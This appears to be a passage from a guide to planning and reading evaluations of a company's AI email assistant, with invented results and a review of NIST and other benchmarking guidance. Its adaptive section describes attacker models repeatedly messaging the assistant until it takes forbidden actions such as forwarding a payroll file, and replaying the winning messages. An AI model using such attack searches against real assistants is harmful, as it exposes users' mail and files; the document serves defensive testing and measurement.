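| Fixed | 500 prompts × 5 runs | 2,500 |
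| Combinatorial | 9 combinations × 100 tasks × 3 runs | 2,700 |
| Sampled | 3,000 prompts × 1 run | 3,000 |
| Adaptive | 60 scenarios × 3 attackers × 3 seeds × up to 20 turns | 10,800 |
| Replay | Saved attacks, sent again | 1,000 |

More than half of the calls go to the adaptive part because each scenario can use up to 180. If the assistant read only internal mail, the company might halve the number of scenarios and use the 5,400 calls this frees to enlarge the random sample from 3,000 to 8,400. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.04% instead of 0.1%.

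Before the first call, the company writes down its claims, the thresholds and the judge's instructions. It also freezes version B until the first four parts are complete. If developers repaired the assistant halfway through, the parts would test different versions of it.

The company needs extra tasks for debugging the harness and adjusting the judge. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends keeping these tasks separate from the items used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, but it says the absolute number of items matters more. Splitting the 500 fixed prompts this way could leave only 125 for the final score and double its standard error, so the company would do better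 to write a few dozen additional tasks for tuning.

### Fixed and combinatorial parts

All the results in this plan are invented. The 500 fixed prompts are office tasks whose outcomes a program can check, such as a meeting booked on the right date. The company runs them twice on version A and three times on version B, in mixed order on the same day.

Version A's pass rate is 83.0% and version B's is 86.2%. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt gives a gain of 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.4. The three runs of version B score 85.6%, 86.4% and 86.6%, so the score can vary by about a point between runs of the same assistant. These results support the claim that B is better than A on the listed tasks, but they don't support that claim for tasks the company left out.

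The fixed tasks also provide a check on the security results, because a version that refused every request would withstand every attack but fail these tasks.

The combinatorial part varies the layout of the inbox, the order of the messages, and the position and style of the employee's request, without changing the task. Each of these four features has three levels. The plan uses nine combinations that form an orthogonal array, so every pair of levels from two different features occurs once.

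Version B's results differ in 6% of comparisons between two runs of an identical prompt and in 11% of comparisons between two formats of the same task, so format affects results beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. Version B passes 85% of tasks when the inbox is in plain text and 78% when it is in JSON, a format for structured data. The difference is 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 11 points.

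As with the nine attack messages, the array can't show that JSON alone causes the drop. With the same 2,700 calls, the company could run 27 suitably chosen combinations once each, which would separate the effect of layout from the joint effects of any two features. It would lose the repeated runs of each prompt, but it can already estimate how much version B varies from the fixed part. If the tasks in the two parts are similar, the 27 combinations are probably the better choice.

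### The sampled part

The company draws 3,000 requests at random from the past three months of its log and runs each on a copy of the inbox as it was when the request was made. It counts a failure when the assistant takes an action the employee didn't ask for. A language model flags possible failures, and people review every flagged reply.

They confirm nine failures, a rate of 0.3% with an interval from 0.16% to 0.57%. The judge may also have missed some, so reviewers read 1,000 random unflagged replies. If they find no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on missed failures at about 0.3% of replies. Adding this to the upper end of the interval gives about 0.9%, so the claim of "below 1%" still holds. If the reviewers had read only 100 unflagged replies, the limit on missed failures would have been about 3%, too high to support the claim.

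With a sample of this size, an assistant whose true failure rate is just under the threshold would also usually miss the standard. Even with a perfect judge, 19 failures in 3,000 would put the upper end of the interval at 0.99%, and 20 would put it above 1%. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.8% would meet the standard less than one time in five.

The result applies only to requests like those in the log. The log probably contains few hostile messages, so a low failure rate provides almost no evidence about attacks.

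### Adaptive and replay parts

Each of the 60 scenarios combines a forbidden action with a setting, such as forwarding the payroll file while summarising the inbox. Three attacker models receive a description of how the company defends the assistant, along with their own earlier messages and the assistant's replies. The assistant starts a new session for every message. A program checks a simulated mailbox for the forbidden action.

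| Attacker | Successful searches out of 180 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 8% |
| Second | 20 | 11% |
| Third | 31 | 17% |
| All three | 65 of 540 | 12% |

At least one search succeeded in 21 of the 60 scenarios, or 35%. The company should report this rate with the budget of 180 replies per scenario, and the 12% rate with the budget of 20 replies per search. Either rate disproves the claim that a determined attacker fails.

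The 35% figure applies only to the scenarios the team wrote, not to every task the assistant might do. The 39 scenarios without a success may still be vulnerable. If each search had a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness, nine independent searches would all miss it 39% of the time.

These searches also can't show whether version B is more secure than version A, because nobody attacked version A. Using 30 scenarios for each version would have allowed that comparison for the same number of calls.

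After these tests, the company repairs version B. Each winning message worked in a new session, so the company can resend it without the messages that came before it. It sends all 65 winning messages five times to the original version B and five times to the repaired version on the same day, using 650 of the 1,000 replay calls. The original obeys 62% of the time and the repaired version 9%. The repair blocks most of the known attacks, but the company would need a new search to learn whether an attacker would find others.

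If no search had succeeded, there would have been nothing to replay. The 1,000 calls could then have been used for 50 searches on a copy of the assistant with a known weakness, to check how capable the attackers were.

### The conclusion these results permit

Based on the invented results, the company could write:

> Version B completes more of our 500 listed tasks than version A. On requests like those of the past three months, it takes an unrequested action less than 1% of the time. Its results depend partly on the inbox format, and we do not know why. In nine searches per scenario, each limited to 20 messages, three attackers caused a forbidden action in 21 of 60 scenarios. A repair blocks most of the successful messages, but we have not tested it against a new search. Until we do, the assistant will ask for the employee's approval before forwarding files, deleting messages or moving appointments.

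The company should not combine the parts into an overall score. The low failure rate in ordinary use and the high success rate of the attackers are both correct, but an average of them would depend mostly on how the company had divided its calls among the parts.

### How published programmes combine designs

Most published programmes and guides cover only some of these designs. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which experts set the standards for good answers and a language model applies them. Its first subject is how AI models report the news. The prompts include questions people asked on forums and social media, questions experts wrote to probe weaknesses, and synthetic prompts that fill gaps in coverage.

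The programme aims to keep 65% of its test set unchanged between rounds and to refresh the rest as the news changes. It locks the core set before each run and does not publish the prompts, so that developers can't tune their models to them.

The two portions need separate scores. Suppose version A of a model scores 80% on both portions in spring. In autumn, version B scores 80% on the stable portion and 70% on the new prompts. Its overall score is 76.5%, which looks like a decline even though its score on the stable portion is unchanged. Running version A on the new prompts would help show whether they are harder.

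The mixture also can't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The forum questions are real, but they are not a random sample of what users ask AI models, and the prompts from the other two sources were included for other reasons.

Goldfarb and colleagues tested their judge against experts. When it sorted cited sources into six types, it scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Its ratings of the sourcing of whole responses had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings, though two AI judges without expert guidance did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. A comparison of models would probably rely on these whole-response ratings, so small differences between models should be interpreted cautiously.

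In the United States, NIST has drafted guidance (AI 800-2) on choosing and running automated benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. It was still a draft when the International Network cited it in July. The NIST centre behind it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

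NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and plans separate guidelines for other types of evaluation. In November 2026 it opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system compared with their usual tools.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, argues that the draft should treat reliability as a goal in its own right. The researchers evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. AI agents often handled technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers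 call these findings preliminary because the set of benchmarks was limited.

An example with 500 tasks illustrates their case for repeated runs. Suppose two assistants each pass 70% of the time. One passes the same 350 tasks in every run, so the company can avoid using it for the other 150. The other has a 70% chance of passing each task in each run, so it would pass only about 84 tasks in all five runs. A single run would not reveal this difference because both assistants would get about the same score.

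The Princeton researchers therefore want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend reporting worst-case results and the severity of failures. They also propose systematic changes to the wording, the data format and the technical conditions. In the worked plan, these proposals would strengthen the fixed and combinatorial parts but would not replace the adaptive part, because a tester can plan all of these changes in advance.

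The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It says evaluators should always judge replies by the same standard, but may need different prompts for different models to find the best each can do. It also recommends checking automatic judges against human labels and keeping the judge's logs as well as the tested model's.

The guide does not cover red-team testing (even when automated), the design of new tests, or the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of how AI agents perform and of how likely models are to behave in certain ways. It says many of its practices still apply to agents, so the company could use them for the fixed tasks. But it has no instructions for running the attackers or for deciding what it means if they fail. The guide suggests a "layered" approach that combines automated tests with other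 kinds.

The ARIA 0.1 pilot comes closer to this. NIST (2025) reports that it combined model testing, red teaming and field testing, and collected both expert judgements and human testers' impressions. It summarised these in "measurement trees", which are meant to let readers explore the different kinds of data behind a summary. That is more useful than a single score if readers look at the separate results.

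### Questions for judging a report

Readers can ask these questions about any published test, and they should allow for the corresponding error when the report does not answer one.

| Question | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Who or what determined the mix of prompts? | Treating the pass rate on a handwritten suite as a rate for ordinary use |
| Would the target have received the same prompts if it had replied differently? | Presenting stored attacks as an adaptive test |
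| How many replies could the attackers obtain per goal, counting every attacker and seed? | Comparing success rates from 20 and 180 replies as if the budgets were equal |
| How often does the same prompt give different results on the same target? | Mistaking random variation for an improvement or an effect of format |
| How many separate tasks and searches does the interval rest on? | Counting repeated runs or reworded copies as independent evidence |
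| Did people check replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged? | Reporting a low failure rate because the judge missed failures |
| Did the same attackers succeed against a target with a known weakness? | Mistaking a weak attacker for a strong defence |
| Did anyone change the target, prompts or judge after seeing results? | Combining results from different products, or tuning the test to get a better score |
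| Can another team obtain the prompts, replies and verdicts? | Accepting a score that nobody outside the original team can check |
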